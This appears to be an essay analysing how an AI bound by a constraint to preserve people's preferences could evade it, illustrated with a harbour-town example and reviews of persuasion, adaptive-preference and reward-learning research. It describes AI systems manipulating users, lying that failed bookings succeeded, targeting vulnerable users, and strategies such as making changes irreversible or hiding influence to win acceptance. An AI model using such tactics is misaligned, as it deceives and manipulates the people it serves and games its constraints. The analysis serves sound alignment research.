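How much this fading protects people depends on whether the AI has to pass the test once or repeatedly. If the AI has to pass only on the day it demolishes the harbour, it can run the campaign the week before. The residents may go back to preferring the harbour, but the harbour will already be gone. If the AI has to keep passing the test, it must keep persuading them, so the campaign's total cost grows each year. The harbour example assumes a single payment of 5 for the campaign, which fits only a one-off test or a change that lasts by itself.

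### Writing assistants

A writing assistant can shift people's views without arguing with them. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used an AI assistant configured to favour one side. The assistant affected the opinions in the posts, which 500 independent judges evaluated, and also shifted the participants' own answers in a later survey. AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023) reports that most participants did not notice the bias and the team was still studying how long the effect lasted.

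Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes research from March 2026 that extended this work to standardised testing, the death penalty and voting rights for people with felony convictions. Mor Naaman, a co-author of the 2023 experiment, told the magazine that few people realise chatbots are pushing them towards a way of thinking.

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat (2026) studied how this happens by interviewing 19 people and analysing 1,291 sessions of writing with AI. Reading the AI's suggestions and deciding whether to accept them became a central part of writing and left people less room to come up with their own ideas. The writers felt in full control because they could always edit the text.

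This is a problem for the idea that higher-order preferences protect people. A resident who doesn't want anyone to talk her out of keeping the harbour may be wary of a sales pitch, but she is less likely to suspect the software that helps her write to the council.

People also defer to AI on much simpler questions. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a group of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, and then saw a biased AI's answer. They changed their answer in about 33% of trials when the AI's answer differed from theirs, and in 0.3% when it matched. Revising a judgement can change how people rank outcomes even if it doesn't change what they want.

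### Actions and choices

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two randomised experiments with 14,779 adults in the UK. In conversations of about seven minutes, an AI urged participants to sign one of eight real petitions, on causes such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, they had to enter their name and email address on a separate website. Participants the AI urged to sign were 12.8 percentage points more likely to do so than a control group in one experiment, and 19.7 points more likely in the other.

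In many cases, however, the AI seems to have prompted sympathisers to act on a preference they already had, so a signature is not evidence of a new preference. The AI increased signing mainly among people who already supported the cause, but changed attitudes mainly among people who did not. The versions that changed attitudes most did not win the most signatures. Prompting sympathisers to act would not help an AI facing the ranking test, because the test depends on the people who object.

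Donations raise the same difficulty. In the remaining experiment of their study comparing AI with human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Participants who had talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave about 21 pence more on average than the control group, and those who had talked to professional fundraisers gave about 7 pence more. About four and a half months later, the researchers offered participants another £1 and could no longer detect either effect.

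A choice between goods comes closer to revealing a preference. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people who often read e-books choose one to receive from a large catalogue. The researchers picked a fifth of the books at random to be "sponsored", so these were no better on average than the rest. Of the participants who used an ordinary search page with sponsored books near the top, 22.4% chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% of those who used a chatbot instructed to promote them.

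Warning participants and labelling the sponsored books lowered that figure only to 55.5%, a difference that was not statistically significant. In another version, the researchers told the chatbot to hide its intent. Fewer participants chose a sponsored book (40.7%), but participants were worse at identifying which books the chatbot had promoted.

Salvi and colleagues then offered participants a dollar for their book. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant differences between the groups. The researchers conclude that the chatbot had created real conviction, since people it had persuaded were about as likely to keep their books as anyone else.

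Another possible explanation is that the chatbot helped participants form a preference where they had none, and that choosing a book may then have strengthened it. The participants probably had no settled ranking of the books in the catalogue. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review research showing that people often value an option more once they have chosen it, especially if their preferences were weak or uncertain to begin with. Overturning the residents' existing preference for their harbour would presumably be harder. Kanwal and Tran also distinguish short-term wants from longer-term commitments and values. Choosing an e-book mostly reveals a short-term want, while a fisherman's attachment to the harbour may be part of how he sees himself.

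Salvi and colleagues next told participants about the promotion and offered them the dollar again. Among those who had talked to a persuasive chatbot, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. Among those who had used the search page, the share fell by only 1.2 points. Some people evidently minded how they had come to choose their book, but most of those who had kept it still wanted it.

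### Whether training finds the loophole

In the persuasion experiments, the researchers told the AI to persuade. An AI could also learn to do this without being told to, if its training rewards results that it can get by influencing people. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) lists several ways this might happen. A language model could imitate the manipulation in novels and other training text, or it could manipulate people because that helps it reach some other goal. Developers also train models on human ratings, and a model that sounds authoritative may win good ratings for wrong answers.

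Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its responses. The researchers retrained the model on the best- and worst-rated conversations, then repeated the process several times. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although they never told the model to manipulate anyone.

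One of their settings closely resembles the loophole. A user asks the model to book a ticket, but the booking system returns an error that the user can't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model reported the error, so it learned not to. Instead, it sometimes claimed the booking had gone through and sometimes tried to talk the user out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. The model had learned by trial and error to use Zinke's second way of satisfying a preference, which is to change what the person wants.

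The false claims suggest that an AI could also pass a preference-level constraint by deceiving people about the outcome, if the constraint relies on what they report. The training rewarded good ratings, and a user who believes the ticket is booked gives a good rating whether or not it is. The AI might even pass by choosing how to ask, since Kanwal and Tran note that people express different preferences in surveys depending on whether they have to choose between options, rate them or put a price on them.

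Williams and colleagues also found that the model could learn to target only some users. In one setting, simulated users told a therapy chatbot about urges to do things like take drugs or steal. Even when only 2% of them rewarded the model for encouraging these urges, it learned to recognise those users from details of their background. It encouraged them and behaved appropriately with nearly everyone else. The objectors whom a constrained AI would need to win over may not be as easy to influence as these users.

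Such behaviour can be hard to detect or prevent. The manipulative models often scored no worse than before on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. The researchers' use of other language models to filter problematic conversations out of the training data helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others. When they let the trained models reason in a hidden scratchpad, some of the reasoning looked like deliberate manipulation, but more often it justified whatever behaviour the training had rewarded.

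The main weakness of these experiments is that the users are simulated. Williams and colleagues designed these users to reward manipulation, and they describe one of their settings as unrealistic. They argue that a small minority of real users might plausibly behave the same way, which would be enough for a model to learn manipulation if it can learn to single them out. The experiments don't measure how often real people would reward manipulation.

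### Conversations with real users

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used AI classifiers to search 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from a week in December 2025 for ones that could distort people's beliefs, value judgements or actions. In their example, a person is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI could distort her beliefs by convincing her that the forest is only scrubland, or her value judgements by pressuring her to put economic needs above the environment, against her own values. It could also distort her actions by writing a public comment for her that misstates her position. Of the three, the pressure on her value judgements comes closest to changing what she wants.

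The researchers found a severe potential for distorted beliefs in only 0.076% of conversations, and lower rates for value judgements and actions. They found signs that beliefs had actually been distorted in 0.048% of conversations, and signs of distorted actions in 0.018%. Some users, for example, had sent messages drafted by the AI and then regretted it. The researchers found no signs of distorted value judgements.

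That last result is weak evidence that AI is not changing people's values. The researchers saw each conversation in isolation and relied on signs such as regret, which someone who had taken on new values without noticing would not show. However, many of the flagged conversations don't look like a campaign to change anyone's values. In those with a potential for distorted value judgements, users almost always asked for the AI's verdict themselves, for instance on whether they had treated a partner badly.

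Sharma and colleagues then analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, to see whether user feedback would encourage such behaviour. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of positive ratings than average. Ratings were also above average where users showed signs of having adopted false beliefs, but well below average where there were signs of distorted value judgements or actions. The researchers attribute the low ratings to the regret that is common in such cases. Training on raw ratings could therefore reward an AI for influencing people as long as they don't regret it during the conversation.

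Developers often train AI systems on scores from a preference model, which is trained to predict which responses people prefer. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses. They wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt an AI into taking over a user's judgement, generated 32 responses to each, and used the preference model to select among them. Selecting more strongly for high scores did not make responses that took over the user's judgement much more or less common. This result is more reassuring than those from the experiments with simulated users, but choosing among 32 existing responses gives an AI far less opportunity to discover new tactics than repeated training does.

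None of these studies placed an AI under an explicit preference-level constraint. In the persuasion experiments, the AI's task was to change people's minds, and in the training experiments, its goal was to get good ratings. A direct test would give an AI some other goal, such as profit, and forbid any outcome that people ranked below the baseline, while letting it talk to them beforehand. Researchers could then make the constraint interfere more with the AI's goal and see whether it tried harder to change people's minds. They could also repeat the test under the fixed reading, where persuasion would no longer help the AI satisfy the constraint, and see whether it stopped trying.

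## Adaptive preferences: when people come to accept a loss

An AI can also meet a preference-level constraint without persuading anyone. It can take something away and wait until people get used to the loss and no longer prefer what they had.

Suppose the AI in the harbour town skips the campaign and builds the offices at once. The residents object, since they value the harbour at 10 and the offices at 4. But over the following years, people who used to spend their mornings on the quay find other things to do and mostly remember the harbour for its smell. The residents come to value it at 3. In their new preference state θ₃, u(O, θ₃) = 4 and u(H, θ₃) = 3, so the offices pass the ranking test. The AI gains the full 50, which is 5 more than it would have netted with the campaign.

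The level test would still rule the offices out, because the residents like them no more than they did at the start.

Unlike in the campaign, the AI in this plan removes the harbour before the residents have changed their minds, so the offices fail the ranking test until the residents adapt. The plan therefore works only if the constraint judges the result after they have adapted. A designer might choose a late date because people often dislike a change while it is new, and judging it on the first day would block many changes that they would soon welcome.

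### The fox and the grapes

The social theorist Jon Elster gave the classic account of this process in an essay, *Sour grapes – utilitarianism and the genesis of wants* (1982). In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. If only satisfied preferences count, keeping the grapes from him costs him nothing, because he doesn't want them. But he thinks they are sour only because he can't have them, so it is hard to justify keeping them from him by pointing to his preferences. An adaptive preference, in this sense, is one that a person forms in response to a restricted set of options. (The economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker uses the word differently, for a pattern in which people value a state more highly once they have lived in it.)

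Elster explains adaptation as a response to the strain of wanting what one can't have. A person's wants shift until the strain eases, without any decision on her part. Elster describes this as happening "behind my back". He contrasts it with character planning, in which a person notices her frustration, understands its cause, and deliberately tries to change what she wants, as the Stoics and Buddhists recommended.

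Suppose a company passes an employee over for promotion. If he comes to feel that the top job was never worth having, his preferences have adapted. If he sets about making good use of the free time his lesser job leaves him, he is engaging in character planning. He might also tell himself that his superiors fear his ability. Elster classes this as wishful thinking, because it distorts the employee's view of the situation, not his wants.

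Adaptation usually lowers a person's opinion of what is out of reach, while character planning aims to raise her opinion of what is available. Adaptation also tends to overshoot, so people end up wanting less than they could get. In the harbour town, residents who have given up on the harbour might also stop expecting to keep the market square, and the AI's next project would then meet fewer objections.

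Elster distinguishes adaptation from manipulation by other people. Contented subjects are useful to their rulers, but he thinks they are content because frustration is hard to bear, not because their contentment serves anyone else. He also doubts that rulers can produce this contentment on purpose. An AI would not need to produce it, however. It would only have to deliberately close an option and predict how people will adjust, so searching its messages would reveal no manipulation.

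The AI might also avoid the period in which the residents object. Elster notes that preferences may adapt to the situation as people perceive it, correctly or not. The AI could announce that the harbour must close in ten years because the channel is silting up, and keep it open until then. The announcement takes nothing away from the residents and contains no argument for offices. If they stop preferring the harbour before it closes, the AI can demolish it without going against anyone's current preference.

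Closing an option can also backfire, since people sometimes want a thing more once they can't have it. Elster calls such preferences counteradaptive. His example is a person who prefers London when living in Paris and Paris when living in London. If the residents came to idolise their lost harbour, the offices would never pass the ranking test.

### If people could adapt to anything

The philosopher Richard Holton argues in a preface to Elster's book *Sour Grapes* (1983) that if people's preferences were infinitely adaptive, whatever anyone did would satisfy them, and the aim of satisfying preferences would give no guidance.

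The same is true of a constraint. Let θₓ be the state people reach after living with outcome x for long enough. If the constraint judges outcomes at that point, x passes the ranking test when

u(x, θₓ) ≥ u(b, θₓ)

If adaptation is unlimited, this holds for every x. Every action is then permitted, and the AI can pursue its goal as though it had no constraint.

Elster's main example counts against relying on satisfaction levels, as the level test does, even though that test seems safer. He asks whether the Industrial Revolution was good for the people of Britain, and imagines that it made them richer but that their wants grew faster than their wealth. They would then be less satisfied than before but unwilling to go back, like the tenant whose tastes changed when she moved house.

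The level test forbids this change. The ranking test permits it under people's later preferences but forbids it under their earlier ones, since Elster supposes they originally preferred the old life. Elster argues that a loss of satisfaction can't always outweigh a gain in autonomy, and that people released from adaptive preferences may become more autonomous but also more frustrated. A level test would therefore stop an AI from exploiting adaptation, but it could also stop an AI from releasing people from adaptive preferences. For example, if an AI opened a school in a village where girls had never expected an education, and some of them then wanted careers they couldn't have, the school might fail the level test.

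### Sen and Nussbaum on deprivation

The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum found the same problem in poor countries. Their objection, as summarised in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* (Breakey, 2010), is that people, especially women, can adapt to plainly unacceptable conditions, and that a theory based only on preferences then treats their acceptance as a reason to leave the conditions alone. Sen's best-known example is a survey from Bengal in 1944, the year after a famine, in which widows complained of ill health far less often than widowers did. Nussbaum describes Vasanti, a woman in an abusive marriage who seems to have thought that the abuse was painful and bad, but that women had to put up with it. Sen and Nussbaum conclude that governments should judge people's lives by their capabilities, meaning what they are able to do and be.

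A preservation constraint would not require an AI to improve Vasanti's life, because the abuse is already part of the baseline. Her case matters because an AI could put other people into conditions that they would come to accept as she did.

Breakey disputes the diagnosis, arguing that Vasanti never came to prefer the abuse. She hated it but accepted it as a fact of life, which he calls resignation. People become resigned when they learn from experience that nothing they do will help, or when others teach them that their wishes don't matter. They keep their preferences but no longer act on them. He thinks most of Sen's and Nussbaum's examples are cases of resignation, so reformers should attack the false belief that women's wishes count for less, and need not dismiss the wishes themselves.

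The ranking test still protects resigned people in principle, because they still prefer what they had. But their preferences are hard to find out, because a resigned resident doesn't complain, sign petitions or turn up at meetings. If the AI infers preferences from such behaviour, it will conclude that she doesn't object to the offices. Adaptation is harder to guard against, because even an AI that knew the adapted residents' preferences perfectly would find that they no longer wanted the harbour.

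### How far people recover from a loss

Research on adaptation mostly measures how satisfied people are with their lives. That is relevant to the level test, but it doesn't settle the ranking test, because a person can be as satisfied as they were before a loss and still wish they could undo it.

The psychologist Richard Lucas used panel surveys, which question the same people year after year, to compare their satisfaction before and after a major event. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *New Study Reports on the State of Human Happiness*, he found that widowed people mostly recovered, but took about seven years. People who divorced or became unemployed did not, on average, return to their earlier level. Lucas also found a lasting fall in satisfaction among people who became disabled, using two nationally representative panels. He followed 679 of them in one panel for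 an average of about seven years before and seven years after they became disabled, and 272 in the other for somewhat shorter periods.

Oswald and Powdthavee (2007), in *Does Happiness Adapt?*, report more recovery. They also used data that followed people over time, and they estimate adaptation to disability at about 30% to 50%, depending on its severity, though they call their calculations illustrative. If the residents of the harbour town recovered to the same degree after falling from 10 to 4, they would climb back to between 5.8 and 7, and the offices would still fail the level test. People may well get over losing a harbour more easily than losing their health, but these studies don't support the idea that people adapt to everything.

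People also misjudge how well they will adapt. Peeters, Smith and colleagues (2012), in *After Adversity Strikes*, found that people with new disabilities expected their well-being to improve significantly but then reported little improvement. Residents who say they will soon get used to the offices may therefore be wrong, and an AI that believed them would overestimate how well its plan satisfied them.

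### Whether permanence speeds acceptance

*Happily Hopeless* (Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2009) compared people who had the same disability but different prospects of recovery. All had just had a colostomy or an ileostomy, operations after which waste leaves the body through an opening in the abdomen and collects in a bag. The change was permanent for 30 patients, while surgeons might later be able to reverse it for 41. The patients rated their lives one week, one month and six months after leaving hospital. The researchers left out any ratings that patients gave after their operation had been reversed.

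| Measure | Group | After one week | After six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction (1–7) | Permanent | 4.06 | 4.52 |
| Life satisfaction (1–7) | Reversible | 4.44 | 3.95 |
| Quality of life (0–10) | Permanent | 5.57 | 6.89 |
| Quality of life (0–10) | Reversible | 5.80 | 5.29 |

Ratings on both measures rose significantly among patients whose condition was permanent. They fell slightly among the others, and although that decline was not statistically significant, the difference in trend between the groups was significant. Both groups reported similar trouble with symptoms, so the permanent patients did not simply have an easier condition.

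Smith and colleagues suggest that people may put off the painful work of accepting a loss while they might not need to, and that the thought of a better future may make the present look worse. In *Optimism*, a Carnegie Mellon University article about the research, Loewenstein compares the patients whose loss is permanent to widowed people, who have no hope of reconciliation.

Many patients dropped out of this small study, and only 33 gave usable answers at both one week and six months, 19 with permanent operations and 14 with reversible ones. The researchers could not assign patients to the groups at random, but anatomy mostly determines who gets a reversible operation, and they adjusted for sex, symptoms and the reason for surgery. They also measured satisfaction, not preferences. They remark that almost nobody would choose a permanent disability over a temporary one, and the patients who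 had grown more content might still have eagerly accepted a cure.

If the finding carries over to other losses, an AI that needs people's acceptance has a reason to make its changes irreversible and to let everyone know that they are. Residents who see the AI fill in the harbour might accept the loss sooner than residents who hear that it will review the closure in five years. Engineers normally keep a change reversible in case it turns out to be a mistake, but a constraint that depends on people's later acceptance would reward the AI for removing that safeguard.

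### Why adapted preferences may deserve respect

A constraint could ignore adaptive preferences, but it would then ignore much of what people want. Nussbaum gives the example of children who wish they could fly and later outgrow the wish. Their preferences have adapted to what is possible, and they are better off for it.

Breakey defends a kind of adaptation that he names after the Hellenistic schools of philosophy, the Stoics and Epicureans. A person finds that a desire is unlikely to be fulfilled and is making her unhappy, and she loses it, either deliberately or almost without noticing. She doesn't conclude, as the fox does, that the thing was never worth having. Losing the desire spares her disappointment, and she stops putting time and effort into a pursuit that isn't working.

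A resident who no longer cares about the harbour also gains some independence, because her happiness no longer depends on what the AI does there. Breakey quotes the Stoic Epictetus, who taught that anyone able to grant or withhold what you want is your master. But if the constraint follows her preferences, she has also given up the objection that kept the AI from building.

Elster regards most adaptation as a threat to autonomy, which for him depends on how a person's wants came about. Breakey replies that people often adapt half-consciously, as when someone burns old photographs or tells himself to grow up, and that this looks deliberate enough to count as choosing one's own ends. Sandven (1999), in *Autonomy, Adaptation, and Rationality*, also rejects Elster's claim that adjusting one's desires to what is possible is incompatible with autonomy.

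A preference can matter even if it has an ugly history. In another of Breakey's examples, Amy's parents forced her to play tennis as a child, hoping to make a fortune from her talent. She is now an adult, free of them, and loves the game, so banning her from playing would harm her. Breakey draws here on the philosopher Donald Bruckner, who argues that many preferences that others dismiss as sour grapes are fully rational. For Bruckner, a person doesn't need to have acquired a preference autonomously, as long as she could autonomously keep it.

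Many disabled people say that they value their lives as they are and would not want to be cured, but others often discount this as adaptation to misfortune. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes objects that one can discount what they say only by assuming that disability is a misfortune, which is what they dispute. She adds that similar reasoning would allow people to dismiss what other minorities say about their own lives. The panel studies do not refute her argument. They followed people who became disabled, not people disabled from birth, so the lasting fall in satisfaction may reflect lost work, other people's prejudice or the upheaval of the change.

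If Barnes is right, an AI that ignored every preference formed under restricted options would overrule people about their own lives. In the harbour town, it might tear down the offices to restore a harbour that nobody wanted any more, dismissing the residents' liking for the offices as only an adaptation.

The philosopher Rosa Terlazzo offers a way to respect adapted preferences without approving of how they came about. She argues that the same adaptive preference can be good for a person from one point in her life and bad for her from another. An experience may change a woman so deeply that what she has adapted to is now better for her than the alternative, while the alternative would have been better for the person she was before. On this view, restoring the harbour could harm the residents as they are now, even though removing it harmed them as they were then. The ranking test cannot account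 for both harms, because it uses only one preference state at a time.

Breakey accepts that adapted preferences give a person good reasons to consent or refuse when something is about to happen to her, but he thinks they are poor grounds for deciding what opportunities other people should have. A resident may have been wise to stop wanting the harbour once it was gone, but her reason was that she could no longer have it, and that is no reason to think her children or the people in the next town should do without one. On this view, an AI may rely on her present preferences when it asks her whether to rebuild the waterfront again, but may not cite them to justify taking away someone else's harbour.

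### Freedom to do otherwise

If some adapted preferences should count and others should not, the constraint needs a test to tell them apart. Philosophers have proposed several, mostly to decide how a government or a fellow citizen should treat people's preferences. An AI that has to pass such a test may be able to influence the result.

By Elster's test, necessity can't have shaped someone's desire to do a thing if they are free to do it, free not to do it, and know this. After the AI has demolished the harbour, the residents are not free to keep it, so their acceptance of the offices doesn't count. Acceptance based on the false announcement about silting doesn't count either, because although the harbour is still there, the residents don't know they are free to keep it.

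To pass Elster's test, the AI must leave the harbour open, and make sure the residents know it can stay open, until they have made up their minds. This blocks removing the harbour and waiting, but not the campaign, which changes the residents' minds while they still have a real choice. Elster admits that a want that passes his test may still come from "all other kinds of disreputable psychic mechanisms", as long as it isn't adaptive.

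Elster tentatively adds a condition that one can check from preferences alone. When people's options change, some preferences may weaken into indifference, but none should reverse. He imagines someone who would rather be a free civilian than a prisoner in a concentration camp, and would rather be a prisoner than a guard. Once in the camp, this person prefers being a guard even to being free. The reversal suggests that the camp has shaped the person's preferences. In the harbour town, the change from θ₀ to θ₃ breaks the condition, since the residents go from preferring the harbour to preferring the offices. But the ranking test only requires that they not prefer the harbour. If the change stopped at indifference, with both options worth 4, the offices would pass the ranking test without breaking Elster's condition.

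One could also test a changed preference by restoring the old option. Elster discusses a farm worker who doesn't want to move to the city but prefers it once he has lived there. He may have learned what city life is like or merely got used to it. If he goes back to the country and soon prefers country life again, he had probably only got used to the city, since lessons from experience usually persist after the return. The test isn't perfect, because an addiction may persist too.

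For the harbour, this would mean closing it for a few years, reopening it, and then asking the residents what they want. An AI that demolishes the harbour makes such a trial impossible. But the colostomy study suggests that residents who know the harbour will reopen may never adapt to losing it, so the trial may not show how they would feel after a permanent closure.

### Endorsement on reflection

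According to Breakey, Bruckner's test is that an adaptive preference is rational if the person would endorse it on examining it, even if she never examines it.

Breakey thinks that most accurate adaptations would pass the test, because nearly everyone wants to be happy and can see that longing for the impossible doesn't help. The AI can therefore pass just by making the harbour impossible to recover. Suppose a resident reflects honestly on her indifference to the harbour and concludes that she is right not to pine for it, because it will not come back. Her reasoning is sound, and the AI has not interfered with it. But her endorsement shows only that she is coping sensibly with the loss, not that the AI was entitled to cause it.

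A test that depends on reflection is also vulnerable to an AI that can shape reflection. Bruckner acknowledges that some reflection is inadequate, but that requiring a person to have full information about the alternatives would ask too much. A standard between these two would still let the AI influence the resident's conclusions, for instance by supplying the facts she considers or helping her put her thoughts into words. Bhat's interviews with people who wrote with an AI suggest that such help can narrow the ideas they come up with while they feel fully in control. If nobody asks the resident to reflect, someone has to predict what she would conclude, and an AI that made this prediction would be judging its own work.

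The test also can't rely on a person's deeper values to expose an adaptation. *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* (Colburn, 2011) discusses the philosopher Marilyn Friedman's example of a wife who doesn't want to wash the dishes but would prefer not to have such disobedient wishes. If she reflects, she will side with obedience. But she may have come to value obedience because her society offered so little to independent-minded women. An AI that controlled people's options for long enough could likewise affect the values they later use to judge their own preferences.

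### Influence that has to stay hidden

Colburn thinks Elster never explains why adaptation is bad, because Elster defines autonomous wants only as those left over after removing the bad kinds. Colburn defines autonomy as deciding for oneself what is valuable and living by that decision. To decide for herself, a person must be disposed to endorse her values on reflection, and that reflection must be independent. She loses that independence if the influence on her is covert, meaning that it explains her preference only while she is unaware of it.

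His example is a cinema that flashes single frames of ice cream during a film. Some of the audience then want ice cream and believe that they want it because it is nice. Anyone who found out about the frames could not go on wanting it only because of them, and would have to come up with another reason or disown the craving. Similarly, the fox can't believe that the grapes are sour while recognising that he believes it only because they are out of reach. Character planning is different, because the person knows what she is doing and why.

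Colburn's distinction covers both subliminal tricks and unconscious adaptation. Bovens (1992), in *Sour grapes and character planning*, instead distinguishes character planning from sour grapes by their results, arguing that only character planning leaves a person with coherent preferences. Bovens' criterion would be easier for an AI to satisfy than Colburn's, because the AI could keep adjusting a resident's other opinions, about fishing, noise and property prices, until they were all consistent with her acceptance of the offices.

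However, covert influence is hard to prove. Colburn's test requires knowing the real explanation of a preference, and an AI that hides its influence may be the only one with that information. The residents can't supply the explanation, because covert influence works only while they are unaware of it.

The AI might do better to tell the residents about its influence afterwards. On Colburn's account, those who then find independent reasons for their preference no longer hold it covertly. In the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, most people who had kept a book that a chatbot had talked them into still wanted it after learning about the promotion. People are good at finding reasons for what they already want, so disclosure could turn many covertly produced preferences into ones that pass Colburn's test.

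The AI could also be open from the start. Suppose it tells the residents that the harbour is going, that they will find this hard, and that it will run classes to help them enjoy the new waterfront. Residents who sign up are planning their characters, and nothing about the process is hidden. Colburn adds in a note that someone who fails to change her own wants might ask an expert to change them using covert techniques. She would know that she had chosen this, even though the techniques themselves were hidden from her. An AI could offer this service to people whose options it had just removed.

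Colburn claims that freedom from covert influence is necessary for independence, but not that it is sufficient, so he could still object to the classes on other grounds. But his test concerns the explanation of the residents' preferences, and here the residents can correctly say that they set out to like the offices because they could no longer have the harbour.

### Khader's appeal to flourishing

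The philosopher Serene Khader judges adaptive preferences partly by their content. In her view, the worrying ones are inconsistent with basic flourishing, formed in conditions that were bad for flourishing, and would probably change if people had better conditions and a chance to scrutinise them. A malnourished woman who sees no reason to eat as well as her husband has such a preference. An autonomy test might not identify her preference as worrying, since she may endorse the arrangement and understand how she came to accept it.

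This test is the hardest to pass by influencing the person concerned. An AI could make people content with too little food, but they would still be malnourished. However, the test offers little protection above a basic minimum. People can flourish in a town with offices on its waterfront, so the residents' acceptance of the offices would count, even if the AI had brought it about by demolishing the harbour. A more demanding idea of flourishing might include a working harbour, but the AI would then need a view about what the residents ought to want, as it would under Forrester's proposal to give more weight to desires for worthwhile things.

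Somebody also has to decide what flourishing requires. Khader wants the people affected to help work this out, which guards against outsiders imposing their own ideal but gives the AI another loophole if it can influence their discussions. Elster warns that agreement can be spurious even without manipulation, because a dissenting minority tends to conform to relieve its own discomfort. The last few residents who thought a decent life in their town included a harbour might give up that view just because everyone around them had.

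## Fixing the protected preferences at a reference time

On the fixed reading, the AI judges every outcome by the preferences people held at a chosen reference time, whatever they come to want afterwards. If the reference time in the harbour town is today, an outcome x passes when

u(x, θ₀) ≥ u(b, θ₀)

and θ₀ stays in the formula even when the residents no longer hold those preferences. Because θ₀ stands on both sides, the ranking test and the level test always agree.

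This removes the AI's reason to run the campaign, because the offices would still fail the test even after the residents came to like them. The AI's best permitted plan is to move the harbour, with or without a campaign, so the campaign would only cut its gain from 20 to 15. Reshaping preferences benefits the AI when V(θ₁) − c > V(θ₀). On the fixed reading, the AI can gain only V(θ₀) whatever state the residents are in, so the condition becomes V(θ₀) − c > V(θ₀), which is false for any positive c.

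It also doesn't help the AI to wait for the residents to get used to losing the harbour, or to remove a resident's wish that nobody talk her out of wanting the harbour. If outcomes include changes to her mind as well as to the waterfront, that wish still counts against the campaign after she stops having it.

The fixed reading only ensures that changing the residents' preferences doesn't change which outcomes the constraint permits. The AI may still have other reasons to influence people, such as getting them to stop protesting or to buy something from its owner.

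### A model of changing preferences

Carroll and colleagues study fixed preferences with a model they call a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process. An ordinary Markov decision process is a standard model of an agent that makes a series of decisions. At each step the world is in some state, the agent takes an action, and the world moves to a new state, perhaps partly by chance. A reward function scores each step, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total. The dynamic version has five parts:

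- S, the possible states of the world
- Θ, the possible cognitive states θ of the person
- A, the actions open to the AI
- T, a transition function, which gives the probability of the next state of the world and the next θ, given the present ones and the AI's action
- R_θ, a separate reward function for each θ

The AI can influence the person because its action affects the next θ. Since each θ has its own reward function, the same person can score the same event differently at different times. The model doesn't determine which score counts, so the designer has to choose an objective. The initial-reward objective uses the person's starting state throughout:

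U = Σ R_θ₀(s_t, a_t, s_t₊₁), summed over the steps t = 0, 1, …, N − 1

Here s_t is the state of the world at step t, a_t is the AI's action, and N is the number of steps. Every term of the sum uses the same θ₀, even though the state of the world changes from step to step.

On one interpretation, developers already do something similar when they learn a reward function from people's feedback and then train an AI to maximise it. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot whose developers record a user's preferences while he approves of his unhealthy thought patterns. The chatbot would keep encouraging those patterns, even if he was bound to question them later.

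A constraint demands less than this objective, because it only forbids outcomes that θ₀ ranks below the baseline. The difference matters in another of the paper's examples, where a person and a robot play a cooking game. The person cares about the team's score and about which job they do. At first they only like delivering plates of soup, but doing a job makes them like it more, and putting one onion in a pot would make them like both jobs equally. A robot that maximises initial reward has a reason to stop the person from ever trying the onions, even when trying them would raise the score, because a person who likes onions will deliver fewer plates.

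A constrained robot with some other goal would usually have no reason to interfere, because under the inaction baseline it could comply by doing nothing.

### Residents who change their minds

Suppose the residents come to prefer a park without any prompting, so that their state is now θ₂. They value the park at 10 and the harbour at 2, and the AI would gain 30 from building the park. The fixed reading forbids this because under θ₀ the residents valued the park at 4 and the harbour at 10. The AI therefore moves the harbour and gains 20, and the residents get something they value at 2. Compared with building the park, the AI is worse off by 10 and the residents by 8, because the constraint protects preferences the residents no longer hold.

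This is a case of lock-in, where one set of preferences stays in force and later changes of mind have no effect. The harm depends on how much the town depends on the AI. The constraint binds only the AI, so the residents could still fill in the harbour and plant the trees themselves. But if the AI runs the only building firms and owns the land, the town will probably not get its park.

Under the initial-reward objective, the AI may resist a person's change of mind. Carroll and colleagues describe an AI that can either show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob or leave him alone. In his natural state, Bob wants the AI never to show him them, but once he has become a conspiracy theorist, he wants it always to do so. If he is already a conspiracy theorist at the reference time, the AI keeps showing him conspiracy theories. If he later loses interest, it draws him back in, although he no longer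 wants it to.

Measuring people's preferences again every few years might not solve this. Bob would probably tell the researchers that he wants to keep seeing conspiracy theories, so the new measurement would match the old one. Each new reference date also gives the AI another chance to use the loophole. If it knows that the town will survey its residents in 2030, it can run its campaign in 2029. Measuring more often keeps the record up to date, but it also makes the fixed reading more like the tracking reading.

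### Learning or noise

People's answers also change when nobody is trying to influence them. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in up to eight respects, such as how many children depended on them, how many years of life they stood to gain and how much they used to drink. Participants completed up to five sessions of 60 comparisons each, over as much as two weeks. Six of the comparisons came up twice in every session, in varying layouts so that participants would not recognise them.

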